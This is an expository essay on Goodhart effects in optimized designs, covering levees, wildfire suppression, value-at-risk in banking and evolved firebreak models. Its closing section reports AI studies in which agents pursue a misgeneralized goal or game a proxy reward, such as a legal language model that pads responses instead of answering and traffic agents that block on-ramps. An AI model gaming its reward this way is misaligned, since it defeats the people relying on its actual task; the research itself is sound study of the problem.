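Suppose a flood plain holds property worth 100 and floods once in 50 years. If each flood destroys everything, the average loss is 100/50 = 2.0 a year. A levee that reduces flooding to once in 500 years lowers the loss to 100/500 = 0.2 a year, a tenth of what it was. But if people feel safe behind the levee and property there grows to 1,500, the average loss rises to 1,500/500 = 3.0 a year, more than before the levee. Tenfold growth in property cancels the benefit, and any further growth makes the average loss higher than it was without the levee.

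If a design does no worse than another in every case, its average loss can't be higher when the shocks are fixed. This can fail when the design changes how often each case occurs. In the levee example, a case is a river level together with an amount of property on the plain. The owners lose no more with the levee than without it in any given case, but their average loss is higher with the levee because it makes cases with 1,500 of property common.

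The comparison is fair only if the levee caused the growth. If property would have reached 1,500 anyway, the loss without the levee would have been 30 a year, and the levee is a great success. The extra property also has value to its owners, and some of it might otherwise have been built on other land that floods.

*Sociohydrology* recounts that, as early as the 1940s, Gilbert White criticized the United States for relying too heavily on flood-protection structures. The best-known cases are disasters. *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality* describes Char Jabbar in Bangladesh, where many people settled behind levees built in 1964. In 1970 a cyclone sent water over the levees and about 6,000 people died. We can't learn from one disaster how many people would have lived there without the levees, or how many smaller floods the levees stopped.

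*A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022), a study of many levees, found that new levees raised the rate of housing development by more than 50% compared with unprotected areas, and that the effect faded over several decades. In the example above, suppose that property would have grown from 100 to 200 without the levee. Growth 50% faster would take it to 250, and the loss would be 0.5 a year, compared with 4.0 without the levee. Extra development on this scale would add to the loss but fall far short of cancelling the levee's protection.

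Other evidence is mixed. In *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, Ding, Lin and colleagues combined records of thousands of American levee systems with about 70 years of land-use data. Overall, urban growth accelerated more behind levees than in the surrounding counties, but in some counties growth slowed after construction. They think regulation may have gradually reversed the effect. Route Fifty's *The US is finally curbing floodplain development, new research shows* (2024) also reports that American developers have built less on floodplains since about 2000 than one might expect. *Uncertainty in Household Behavior Drives Large Variation* (2025) attributes much of the uncertainty about the effect's size to how households behave.

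The levees built after the Flood Control Act of 1936 protected about 5% of the country's land. Ouazad and Kahn compared neighbourhoods on either side of the protected areas' boundaries over several decades. House prices rose on the protected side, but population density went up or down depending on the statistical specification. They then simulated two kinds of policymaker. One who can commit to a long-term plan builds levees but lets them gradually decay, because a promise to maintain them would attract more people. One who cannot commit builds a much larger system and attracts three to four times as many people to the flood plain. These figures come from a fitted model, not observed policies, but they suggest that much of people's response to levees depends on what they expect the government to do next.

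A flood map might also change where people build. American rules on insurance and construction apply inside a mapped zone where the chance of flooding is at least 1% a year. In *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain* (2024), Sanchez, Lawrimore and colleagues found that 24% of all developed land in 2,330 counties lay within 250 metres outside this zone. In that strip, 15% of the land was developed, compared with 6% inside the zone and 4% more than two kilometres away. They argue that the maps make the land just outside look safe. But between 2001 and 2019 the developed area grew by 17–20% at every distance outside the zone, so growth was not unusually fast near the line. People have also long built towns along rivers, which would produce much the same pattern without any maps.

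### The fires that crews can't put out

Fire crews can put out mild fires much more easily than intense ones, so most of the fires that escape are intense. Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024), in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, call this the suppression bias. They distinguish it from the better-known suppression paradox, in which vegetation that would have burned builds up and makes later fires harder to stop.

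To isolate the bias, they simulated fires under five levels of suppression, from none to the most that crews could achieve, with the same ignitions, weather and vegetation for each. They ran 5 million fires across a range of dryness levels and another 5 million across a range of fuel levels. With maximum suppression, the share of each fire that burned at high severity was on average more than twice as large as with no suppression. In the model, average severity rose by as much as it would from 102 years of climate change. The largest 1% of fires accounted for 91% of the burned area with maximum suppression, compared with 4% with none.

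Suppression still reduced the total area burned. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 mild fires and 10 severe ones start each year, and that crews put out 81 of the mild ones and one of the severe ones. Nine of each remain, so the share of severe fires has risen from 10% to 50%, although there are fewer of them. This bias need not raise losses by itself, but it makes a second design less effective if that design is tuned to the typical fire. A fuel break that stops only mild fires would work against 90% of the original fires but only half of those that now reach it.

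Fuel build-up can also turn fires that would have been mild into severe ones. Kreider and colleagues left it out of their simulation, in which no fire affected a later one, and they say their results may therefore understate the total effect of suppression. The results resemble American records, in which 1% of fires account for 98% of the burned area. But fuel build-up and a warmer climate also affected the fires in those records, so the match doesn't show how much the bias contributed.

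Suppression did better in *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes*, which simulated Mediterranean landscapes. The strongest active suppression cut the burned area by up to about 89%, and large fires burned a smaller share of the total. An agency that cares only about burned area might reasonably keep putting out every fire it can, but one that cares about severity might prefer what Kreider and colleagues call progressive suppression, in which crews concentrate on intense fires and let milder ones spread. In their simulation, this reduced the share of each fire that burned severely by 15–17% compared with no suppression.

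### Changed exposure and changed hazard

In the levee example, water still comes over the levee once in 500 years, as the planner forecast. Only the exposure changes, meaning the property in the water's way, and this alters $L$. Fuel build-up changes the hazard itself, and so alters $P$, because the same spark in the same weather now starts a hotter fire.

The same mathematics still describes both. The annual loss behind the levee is $p(x)V(x)$, where $p$ is the probability of a flood and $V$ is the value of the property. Its slope is $p'V + pV'$. A planner who assumes that nobody will build leaves out $pV'$, just as an agency that assumes the vegetation won't change leaves out the second sum in the earlier formula. If we count the amount of property as part of the shock, the two omissions are identical.

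Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of causal Goodhart requires only that the regulator's own action breaks the relationship between the proxy and the goal. The levee and the build-up of fuel both meet this definition. Before the levee is built, multiplying the flood frequency by the existing property gives the correct loss of 2.0. Afterwards, the same method gives 0.2, but the true loss is 3.0. The suppression bias is a more doubtful case, because crews who put out mild fires don't make any other fire more severe. A planner with good records of sparks and weather, and a good model of what crews can do, could have predicted the new mix of fires without updating those records.

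The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, because restricting construction can limit a town's exposure but won't reduce the fuel in a forest. Sometimes both problems occur together. According to UC Davis, researchers who modelled the Sny Island levee on the Mississippi estimated that it prevents about $51 million of flood damage a year. It also raises the water at Hannibal, Missouri, by up to 8 feet. Up to a third of the homes behind the levee faced a higher risk of damage than they would have without it, because a levee failure is so destructive. House prices appear to reflect some of this. *Private Benefits from Public Investment in Climate Adaptation and Resilience* reports that homes behind levees gained 3–4% in value, while those in nearby areas that received the diverted risk lost 1–5%.

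### Traders with the same risk model

Many designers can also change the shocks together, even if none has much effect alone. *Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) describes risk from shocks that a system itself generates or amplifies. Many banks use value-at-risk models, which estimate from past prices how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. If the estimate gets too high, the bank sells some of its holdings. When many banks hold similar assets and use similar models, they sell at the same time. Their sales push prices down further, which raises the estimated risk and leads to more selling. Past prices may have been an accurate guide to risk when few traders followed this rule, but they can be less accurate once many do.

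Danielsson and Shin's main example is the stock market crash of October 1987. Funds worth about $100 billion, or 3% of the market, were following portfolio insurance, a strategy that limits losses by selling shares as their prices fall. In the three trading days before the crash, the market fell by about 10%. Under the strategy, the funds should have sold about $12 billion of shares in response, but they had sold only about $4 billion, so heavy selling was still to come when trading opened on Monday 19 October. Each fund relied on always being able to find buyers, but it could no longer count on this when so many funds needed to sell at once. An official inquiry blamed such strategies for the size and speed of the fall. Danielsson and Shin's account is a history of one crisis, so it can't show how far prices would have fallen without these strategies.

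They compare such crises to the opening of London's Millennium Bridge in 2000. People walking at random push a bridge slightly from side to side, and their pushes normally cancel out. When the bridge swayed, everyone adjusted their balance at the same moment, which made it sway more. In later tests, the movement grew only slightly until 156 people were on the bridge, but ten more people made it grow sharply. A test with 100 people would have supported the assumption that the pushes cancel out.

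A single small bank can ignore its effect on prices with little error, because its own sales barely move the market. The error becomes large only when we treat the rule that all the banks follow as the design. The regulator in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme therefore corresponds better to an actual financial regulator than to any one bank. British authorities seem to have recognized this after the attacks of September 2001, when they suspended a solvency test for life insurers for several weeks. The test required insurers to show that they could survive a further 25% fall in the market, and enforcing it could have pushed them to sell.

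### Opponents who choose the shock

Unlike traders and house builders, an opponent sets out to cause losses. Suppose an arsonist studies the two-region forest and always starts a fire where it will do the most damage. The tuned design then suffers its worst loss, 10.95, every time. The even split still loses only 2.00, because a fire does the same damage in either region.

Retraining is a poor defence against an arsonist who adapts to the design. After a year in which every fire starts in the quiet region, the agency moves most of its protection there, and the arsonist switches to the busy region. The agency can avoid this cycle by working out how the arsonist would respond to each design. This requires knowing what the arsonist wants, but doesn't require a fire record.

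Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other sees the move before responding. Kehrenberg and colleagues connect such games to performative prediction, and they count adversarial attacks as a case of it. In these attacks, someone makes small changes to an input so that an AI model gives a different answer. Perdomo and colleagues' guarantees for retraining do not cover the arsonist, because they assume that a small change in the design has only a small effect on the shocks. The arsonist starts every fire in the quiet region when the busy one has 51% of the protection, and every fire in the busy region when it has 49%. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) identifies this assumption of a smooth response as the main difference between performative prediction and models of strategic behaviour, which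 start from what the agents want.

### Shocks that don't respond

A design can also fail under shocks it can't affect. Danielsson and Shin contrast the swaying of the Millennium Bridge with storms and earthquakes, which come from outside. Strengthening a bridge doesn't change the probability of an earthquake, so $P_x$ is the same for every design and the second sum in the formula is zero. If the bridge collapses because the engineers underestimated how often strong earthquakes occur, their forecast was wrong before they built anything. People may crowd into a city they believe is earthquake-proof, which raises exposure much as a levee does. But that can't explain why a bridge designed from a record of weak earthquakes collapses in a strong one when it is carrying no more traffic than the engineers expected.

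## Does optimization create the gap or expose a wrong forecast?

The bridge engineers' forecast was wrong before they optimized anything. Such an error may not seem to count as a Goodhart effect, because optimization only exposes it, and a Goodhart effect requires optimization to cause the breakdown.

That argument would also rule out Manheim and Garrabrant's example of a curve fitted with too few terms. The curve lacked a term before anyone used it, but the omission did no harm until someone relied on the curve to choose an extreme setting. A better test is to apply the same forecast error to an optimized design and an unoptimized one, and compare the damage.

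### The same error applied to two designs

The even split can serve as the unoptimized design in the two-region forest. If half the shocks come in the quiet region instead of the forecast 1%, the tuned design's average loss rises from 1.20 to 6.03, while the even split's stays at 2.00. This increase requires both the tuning and the forecast error. On this test the failure is a Goodhart effect, even though the forecast was wrong from the start.

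Other forecast errors do harm even without tuning. If shocks arrive where the designer expected but each does twice the expected damage, damage rises from 1.20 to 2.40 for the tuned design and from 2.00 to 4.00 for the even split. The increase is larger for the even split, which wasn't tuned, so we can't blame the tuning.

One objection is that the damage depends on the design, not on how anyone arrived at it. An agency that put 91% of its protection in the busy region because its crews live there would suffer the same jump from 1.20 to 6.03 without having optimized anything.

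This is true, but the forecast error doesn't consistently hurt arbitrary choices. The actual cost is 0.93 higher than the modelled cost with 70% of the protection in the busy region, and 0.93 lower with 30% there. An agency that tossed a coin between these two splits would be right about its costs on average, despite its wrong forecast. An agency that minimizes the modelled cost always puts little protection where it expects few shocks, and such designs suffer most if shocks turn out to be more evenly spread.

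*Deciding When to Decide* (2026) sets up a statistical test of whether a decision that was optimal under old conditions is now much worse than the best decision for the new ones. The test would help an agency decide whether to rebuild its firebreaks, but it can't show that optimization caused the problem, because an untuned design can also be far from the new optimum. For example, if half the shocks come in the quiet region, a forest with only a tenth of its protection in the busy region has an expected loss of 5.56, compared with 2.00 for the best split.

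### Value at risk and expected shortfall

The published work closest to this test is about the measures banks use to report risk. Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2021), in *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*, describe their main negative result as "an example of Goodhart's law". The result concerns value at risk (VaR), the measure that, in Danielsson and Shin's account, led the banks to sell at the same time.

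The VaR of a position at the 99% level is the smallest amount that its loss has at least a 99% chance of not exceeding. For a loss $Y$ and a level $p$,

$$\mathrm{VaR}_p(Y) = \inf\{x : P(Y \le x) \ge p\}.$$

Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss in the worst cases, those beyond the chosen level:

$$\mathrm{ES}_p(Y) = \frac{1}{1-p}\int_p^1 \mathrm{VaR}_s(Y)\,ds.$$

In the forest example, the effect of a small forecast error can depend heavily on which measure the agency minimizes. Suppose the agency minimizes the 99% VaR instead of the average loss, and must leave at least 1% of the protection in each region. The forecast puts exactly 1% of shocks in the quiet region, so losses there don't affect the VaR, and the agency moves 99% of the protection to the busy region. The VaR is then 1.01, although a shock in the quiet region causes a loss of 100. If the quiet region gets 1.1% of shocks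 instead of 1%, the VaR rises from 1.01 to 100. With the design that minimizes average loss, the same error raises the average loss from 1.20 to 1.21.

Embrechts and colleagues turn this kind of comparison into a general definition. An investor has a model $X$ of the risks, which really follow $Z$, and chooses the position $g_X$ that has the lowest risk under the model. If $\rho$ is the risk measure, the quantity of interest is

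$$\underbrace{\rho(g_X(Z))}_{\text{actual risk}} - \underbrace{\rho(g_X(X))}_{\text{perceived risk}}.$$

This is the counterpart of $J_P - J_Q$ for a tuned design. Embrechts and colleagues call it the solvency gap, because a bank that sets aside capital for the perceived risk will have too little if the actual risk is higher. They call a risk measure robust against optimization if, for some optimal position, this gap shrinks to zero as the true risks approach the model.

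They prove that VaR fails this requirement at every level between 0 and 1, whichever standard measure of distance between the model and the truth is used. The conditions are mild. The risks must have a continuous distribution without gaps, the market price of risk must have an upper limit (a condition they say can be relaxed), and the limits on the investor's position must leave the investor a real choice.

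ES generally passes. The proof requires that prices and position limits vary continuously, except in cases with zero probability, and that the price has a continuous density. The position limits must also grow no faster than some power of the risks, and the measure of distance must account for the size of extreme losses. Embrechts and colleagues warn that if the average loss could be infinite, minimizing ES may be as problematic as minimizing VaR. They note that researchers have used models with infinite averages for banks' operational losses and climate change.

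These results reverse the usual ranking of VaR and ES, which applies both measures to the same fixed position. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) explains that VaR is much less sensitive to outliers than the average is. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability moves to an extreme loss $\kappa$, the average changes by roughly $\varepsilon\kappa$, which has no upper limit. ES has the same weakness. Banks, however, choose their positions knowing which measure the regulator will use, and VaR can jump for a position chosen for its VaR, even though it is steady for a typical position that wasn't. This is stronger evidence than the forest example that optimization creates fragility, because even a tiny forecast error is enough to cause the jump.

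Regulators have already moved in this direction, partly for this reason. According to *On the asymptotic shape of quantile surfaces* (2026), the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, has replaced VaR with ES for market risk. The European Union plans to enforce the change from January 2027, but European insurance rules still use VaR.

### Why the optimal position has a jump

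In one of Embrechts and colleagues' simulations, the investor uses a model in which a loss follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1. The investor can keep all, part or none of the loss and is paid for each unit kept, at a higher rate when the total loss is larger. The investor must earn at least 1, and would earn 2 by keeping the whole loss in every case.

An investor who minimizes the 99% VaR can ignore the worst 1% of cases, in which the loss exceeds 4.61. Keeping the entire loss in those cases doesn't raise the VaR but earns about 0.32, almost a third of the required income. In all other cases, the investor needs to keep only the first 0.77 of the loss, so the VaR is 0.77. Once the loss passes 4.61, the part the investor keeps jumps from 0.77 to the whole loss.

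Embrechts and colleagues prove that every VaR-optimal position in their setting has such a jump. Without one, the investor could take on more loss in the disregarded cases and use the extra income to reduce the losses that count. An earlier version of their paper (2019) shows that no optimal position exists in a complete market with no limits on positions, because the investor can lower the VaR indefinitely by accepting ever larger losses in the disregarded cases.

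Suppose the exponential distribution's rate parameter is really 0.999 instead of 1, which makes the average loss about 0.1% larger. The probability of a loss above 4.61 then rises from 1% to about 1.005%. Because that probability now exceeds 1%, the VaR of the optimized position jumps from 0.77 to 4.61. If the investor had kept the whole loss, the VaR would have risen only from 4.605 to 4.610. An equally small error in the other direction would not have changed the optimized position's VaR.

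The same thing happens with a Pareto distribution, which has a heavier tail. In the example Embrechts and colleagues plot, their formula gives a perceived VaR of about 0.73, which jumps to about 2.5 as soon as the model underestimates the tail.

Larger samples don't solve this problem. Embrechts and colleagues also simulated investors who estimated the parameter from a sample, repeating the procedure 10,000 times for each sample size. The mean squared difference between actual and perceived risk fell as the samples grew for ES, but not for VaR. About half of the estimates are too optimistic however large the sample, and with VaR even a tiny error in that direction triggers the whole jump.

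Optimizing expected shortfall (ES) gave much better results. If the true parameter was within 50% of the estimate, the actual ES at the 97.5% level stayed between 1.146 and 1.152. Keeping the whole loss would have given an ES of 4.69 under the original model. This investor also had a wrong forecast and optimized just as fully, but kept nearly all of the benefit.

### How much damage comes from the measure

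Keeping the whole loss earns twice the required income, so it isn't quite a fair comparison. An investor who keeps half of every loss earns exactly the required 1 without optimizing anything. The table compares this position with the two optimized ones, using the same exponential model and 0.1% error. VaR is at the 99% level and ES at the 97.5% level, as in the Basel rules.

| Position | VaR expected | VaR actual | ES expected | ES actual |
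|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of every loss | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.34 | 2.35 |
| Lowest VaR | 0.77 | 4.61 | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| Lowest ES | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

An investor who really cares about VaR suffers a clear Goodhart effect. An error that hardly affects the simple position leaves the optimized position with twice the simple position's VaR.

The forecast error hardly matters to an investor who cares about ES. Even when the forecast was exactly right, the position with the lowest VaR had a higher ES than the simple position, 2.71 against 2.34. The extra risk came from minimizing a measure that leaves out the worst 1% of cases, which is a form of reward misspecification. The forecast error made that risk visible in the VaR but did not make the position much more dangerous.

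*Goodhart's Law and Risk Optimization* (Wang, 2021) presents the result as a "Goodhart's law for risk measures" and calls VaR optimization "too greedy". Its examples come from the 2008 financial crisis. From 2006, a group at the Swiss bank UBS noticed that the bank's risk systems treated AAA-rated securities as almost riskless, even though they paid a premium. Between February 2006 and September 2007, UBS increased its investment in AAA-rated collateralized debt obligations, which are bundles of debt, more than tenfold. A unit of the insurer AIG sold protection on the safest layers of similar bundles, and the unit's chief executive said in August 2007 that it was hard to imagine losing a dollar on them.

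Both firms accepted a chance of enormous losses that was negligible according to their models, as in a VaR-optimal position. But the estimates of default risk were wrong before UBS started buying, and the examples include no comparable bank that held the same kind of assets without trying to exploit its risk system. The examples show that such positions exist in practice, but not how much of the loss was due to optimization.

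The tuned forest, by contrast, passes Embrechts and colleagues' test. Its designer minimizes an average loss, and each additional percentage point of shocks in the quiet region adds only about 0.1 to that loss, without a jump. But an error of 49 percentage points still adds 4.83. Embrechts and colleagues acknowledge that their definition requires the gap to vanish as the model approaches the truth but doesn't specify how quickly the gap grows as the model gets worse.

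The damage from a given forecast error therefore depends on what the designer minimizes. An error of a tenth of a percentage point can be disastrous if the designer minimizes VaR. A designer who minimizes an average loses little from moderate errors but may still lose heavily from large ones.

### Forests selected on a single spark

In the examples so far, someone calculates the best design from an explicit forecast. Zhou, Carlson and Doyle (2002), in *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance*, studied designs that evolve instead. They started with 1,000 random forests, each on a 16-by-16 grid, and divided them equally between two types they called tortoises and hares.

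Each forest has two offspring per generation, and in one of them an average of one site switches between tree and empty. The simulation then removes every forest with a yield below 0.4, then the worst of the rest until no more than 1,000 remain. It always keeps the best 50 of each type, however badly they do.

Tortoises and hares differ only in how the simulation measures their yield. A tortoise's score is its average yield over all possible sparks, weighted by their probabilities. A hare's score is its yield after a single spark, and all hares in a generation get the same spark. Sparks are most likely near the top left corner of the grid. Under the formula Zhou and colleagues used, a spark lands in the bottom right quarter only about once in 445 generations.

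At first, neither type has an advantage, because all the forests are random. As they evolve, both develop firebreaks around the top left corner, but only the tortoises keep one near the bottom right, because extra trees there raise a hare's score in almost every generation. The hares usually have higher yields and occupy nearly all the places, leaving the tortoises with their guaranteed 50. Then a rare spark hits the bottom right, the hares' yields fall below 0.4, and all but 50 of them die. The tortoises spread into the empty places until the hares outcompete them again. Without guaranteed places, one type takes over within about ten generations. Winning tortoises survive indefinitely, but winning hares eventually evolve to the point where one rare spark kills them all.

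The distribution of sparks never changes in this model, so the hares' fragility isn't a response to a changed environment. The hares' score is also unbiased, since for any particular forest its average over all sparks is exactly the tortoises' score. The hares become fragile because selection acts after each spark. In hundreds of generations out of every 445, it favours forests with no protection against the rare spark, so almost no protected hares remain when that spark arrives.

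Someone who thinks that optimization only exposes wrong forecasts could reply that every generation of hares relies on a record of one spark, which is about the worst forecast possible. That is reasonable, and it makes the hares an extreme case of tuning to a short record. But the record was just as short in the first generation, when hares were no more fragile than tortoises. They became fragile over many generations of selection on such short records.

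Zhou and colleagues also replaced the tortoises with forests that were scored on single sparks, like the hares, but mutated more slowly. The results were similar, although these forests took longer to develop firebreaks. This suggests that a noisy score does less harm when designs change slowly relative to how often shocks occur.

The tortoises are highly optimized too, but the rare spark doesn't destroy them. Optimization is dangerous here only because the hares' score in any one generation omits nearly all the possible sparks. Zhou and colleagues describe the model as a severe abstraction of biology, and the cycle depends partly on assumptions such as the 50 guaranteed places. Still, the model clearly shows that selection can produce fragility even when the distribution of shocks never changes.

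### Disappointment without harm

Optimization can also create a gap between expected and actual costs without making anyone worse off. Suppose an agency compares 100 firebreak plans, each with a true average cost of 10. The agency's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The lowest estimate will be about 7.5 on average. If the agency builds that plan, it will expect a cost of about 7.5, but the average cost will be 10, as it would have been with any other plan.

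Smith and Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces some of their examples, in which higher values are better. When three options are equally good, the estimate for the one that looks best is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and with ten options the average error grows to 1.54.

Ben-Haim gives a short proof that the effect doesn't depend on the options being equal. The chosen option has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as high as the best option's error. The best option's error is zero on average because each estimate is unbiased, so the average disappointment from the chosen option is never negative.

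The example of the agency's 100 plans clearly meets one part of the test for a Goodhart effect. If the agency had picked a plan at random, its estimate would have been right on average, so selection created the entire gap of 2.5. But the plan it chose costs no more than any other. This is the simplest form of regressional Goodhart, in which a better score is partly luck.

When options differ in true value, choosing the apparent best usually helps, even though it tends to fall short of its estimate. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives new figures for three options with true values of −1, 0 and 1 and estimation errors with a standard deviation of 1. The average shortfall is 0.54, more than twice the 0.22 first published, but the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. Even if every mistake meant picking the worst option, the average true value would be 0.46,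 compared with zero for a random choice.

The optimizer's curse also affects designs tuned to a sample of shocks. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of methods for making decisions under uncertain probabilities, notes that decisions optimized on a sample can disappoint even when new data come from the same distribution. So if a firebreak plan does worse than its simulations predicted, that alone doesn't show that the climate has changed or that the agency would have done better with a plan it hadn't optimized.

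The two problems also respond differently to a correction. Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior expectation, which pulls extreme estimates towards that expectation. If the agency knows that its 100 plans are about equally good, this raises the estimate for the apparent best from 7.5 to nearly 10. The correction removes the disappointment, and the agency has lost nothing by building that plan. Correcting the predicted loss in the two-region forest from 1.20 to 6.03 would also remove the disappointment, but an agency that kept the same design would still lose three times as much as with an even split.

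## Wrong rewards and changed conditions in trained AI systems

AI researchers can repeat an experiment with only one thing changed, whereas nobody can rerun a real fire season with the same weather and a different firebreak plan. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. Researchers can train one agent with the reward they intend and another with a faulty one, leaving everything else the same. They can also keep the reward and change the conditions, meaning the situations the agent starts in and the rules by which its surroundings respond. If wrong aims and wrong forecasts are separate causes of failure, each should be able to cause a failure on its own.

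### The moved coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, kept the reward correct but changed the conditions after training. Their best-known agent played CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned a reward. During training the coin was always at the far right, and the agent became good at reaching it. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still ran to the right-hand end and usually ignored the coin on the way. It picked up the coin only somewhat more often than a player who couldn't see it would have by accident.

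Shah and colleagues, who published further examples in 2022, named this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills under the new conditions but uses them to pursue something other than the reward. An agent that got stuck when the levels changed would have failed differently. Langosco and colleagues consider goal misgeneralization potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because an incompetent agent can only cause accidents.

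The exact goal that the CoinRun agent learned is hard to identify. During training, a second network, the critic, estimated how promising each situation was. It rated situations near the end wall highest, whether or not a coin was there. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The agent's behaviour therefore fitted the goal of moving right, while the critic's ratings fitted the goal of reaching the wall, and neither was the goal that the reward specified.

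In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time. The target had always been a yellow line during training, so more training of the same kind could not have taught the agent whether color or shape mattered.

Training an agent on a game with keys and chests is more like tuning for expected shocks. Each key opens one chest, and only opening chests earns a reward. The training games had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. The test games had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though it could use only half of them.

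*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows when this kind of failure can occur. Suppose a mouse is trained to find cheese in mazes, with rewards from 0 to 1, and the cheese is in the top left corner in all but 1% of them. A mouse that always goes to that corner loses at most 0.01 in average reward. Training rarely finds the very best policy (the rule an agent uses to choose its actions), and if it gets only to within 0.01 of the best average, it may produce the mouse that ignores the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the share of unusual cases in training is no larger than the gap between the average reward that training reaches and the best possible average.

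In their experiments, ordinary training failed in two of three games unless about 10% of the levels were unusual. In the third game, about 1% was enough. Langosco and colleagues had found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of CoinRun's training levels removed most of the problem.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested methods that favour training levels with high regret, where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. If the mouse ignores the cheese, these methods pick mazes with the cheese away from the corner. The strongest version worked at every nonzero share of unusual levels they tried, down to one in 100,000, but it relied on a program that calculated the best possible result for each level. A version that estimated that result from experience did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests.

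These agents differ from the tuned forest because they faced no trade-off. The mouse can see where the cheese is, so going to the cheese is the best policy in every maze, however often the cheese moves. The forest designer lowers the modelled cost by neglecting the quiet region, but the mouse gains nothing by ignoring the cheese in unusual mazes.

If the cheese were sometimes away from the corner during training, perfect optimization would make the mouse go to the cheese instead of the corner. The forest in the two-region example, by contrast, is already perfectly optimized for its forecast. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that training for much longer made the agents slightly more robust in one game. If the cheese is always in the corner during training, going to the cheese and going to the corner earn the same reward, and the mouse's behavior depends on which policy is easier to learn.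 Goal misgeneralization shows that the right reward isn't enough when conditions change, but it is weak evidence that optimizing harder for the old conditions causes the failure.

### A legal model rewarded for style

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) used a wrong reward but kept the conditions the same. They trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward depended on the number of citations, legal terms and words in a response, and gave no credit for correct answers. The test questions were new to the model but came from the same 16 tasks as the training questions.

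During training, the reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7. Sahoo and Shenk also recorded a true reward, which had no effect on training and stayed close to zero throughout. It was 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. The share of 320 test questions that the model answered correctly fell from 50%, the rate expected from guessing, to 7%.

The true reward changed little because the model mostly stopped giving answers. Before training, it gave a properly formatted answer to 90% of the test questions. Its right answers slightly outnumbered its wrong ones, so the average true reward was about 0.10. After training, it answered only 11% of the questions, and the average fell to about 0.03. Whether this counts as a small loss or a collapse depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

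The model may have reached its length limit before it could answer. Sahoo and Shenk limited each response to 256 tokens, which are words or parts of words, and asked for the answer at the end. The reward kept rising with length up to about 308 words, more than would fit, so the responses grew until they reached the limit. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't yet tell whether the model learned to avoid answering or the limit cut its answers off. The reward encouraged the extra length in either case, but a higher limit might have prevented much of the damage. The results also come from a single training run of one model.

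*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) provides a better-controlled comparison. In one of its simulations, a few automated cars share the roads with human drivers. The aim is to reduce everyone's total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Agents trained on speed learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

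When the automated cars imitated human drivers, the simulator's penalty for commuting time was 2,280. Training them on average speed, the proxy, raised the penalty to 57,380, while training them on commuting time itself lowered it to 930. Laidlaw and colleagues also found, in simulations of diabetes treatment and pandemic policy and in a simple game about watering tomatoes, that agents trained on the proxy did worse than the policy they were compared with, while agents trained on the true reward did better. Since the environment was the same for both, the reward must explain the difference.

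### The four combinations

The table sorts these results by whether the reward was right and whether the conditions changed. The bottom right cell contains a hypothetical variant of CoinRun.

| | Conditions unchanged | Conditions changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Right reward** | Training on commuting time cuts its cost from 2,280 to 930 | The CoinRun agent runs past a moved coin |
| **Wrong reward** | Training on speed raises the cost to 57,380; the legal model's accuracy falls from 50% to 7% | An agent rewarded for reaching the wall also runs past a moved coin |

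The failures in the top right and bottom left cells show that a changed environment and a wrong reward can each cause trouble alone. The top left cell shows that training doesn't always make things worse.

The two coin agents are like the two forest agencies that chose the same firebreaks for different reasons. While the coin lies next to the wall, rewarding an agent for reaching the coin has the same effect as rewarding it for reaching the wall, so both agents may behave identically after the coin moves. Langosco and colleagues explain that such cases can be told apart by scoring each agent with the reward it was trained on. The agent trained to reach the wall still earns the full reward, but the agent trained to collect coins scores badly.

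This test distinguishes a wrong reward from a right one, but it doesn't show whether the wrong reward would have done harm even if conditions hadn't changed. The wall reward was harmless until the coin moved, while the speed reward did harm in the simulator Laidlaw and colleagues chose it for.

### A reward that works only in familiar situations

The traffic simulator's rules never changed, but the agents created situations that almost never occur with human drivers, such as a car stopping indefinitely on an on-ramp. Speed looked like a reasonable proxy because higher speeds go with shorter commutes in ordinary traffic, but this wasn't true of the traffic created by the agents trained on speed.

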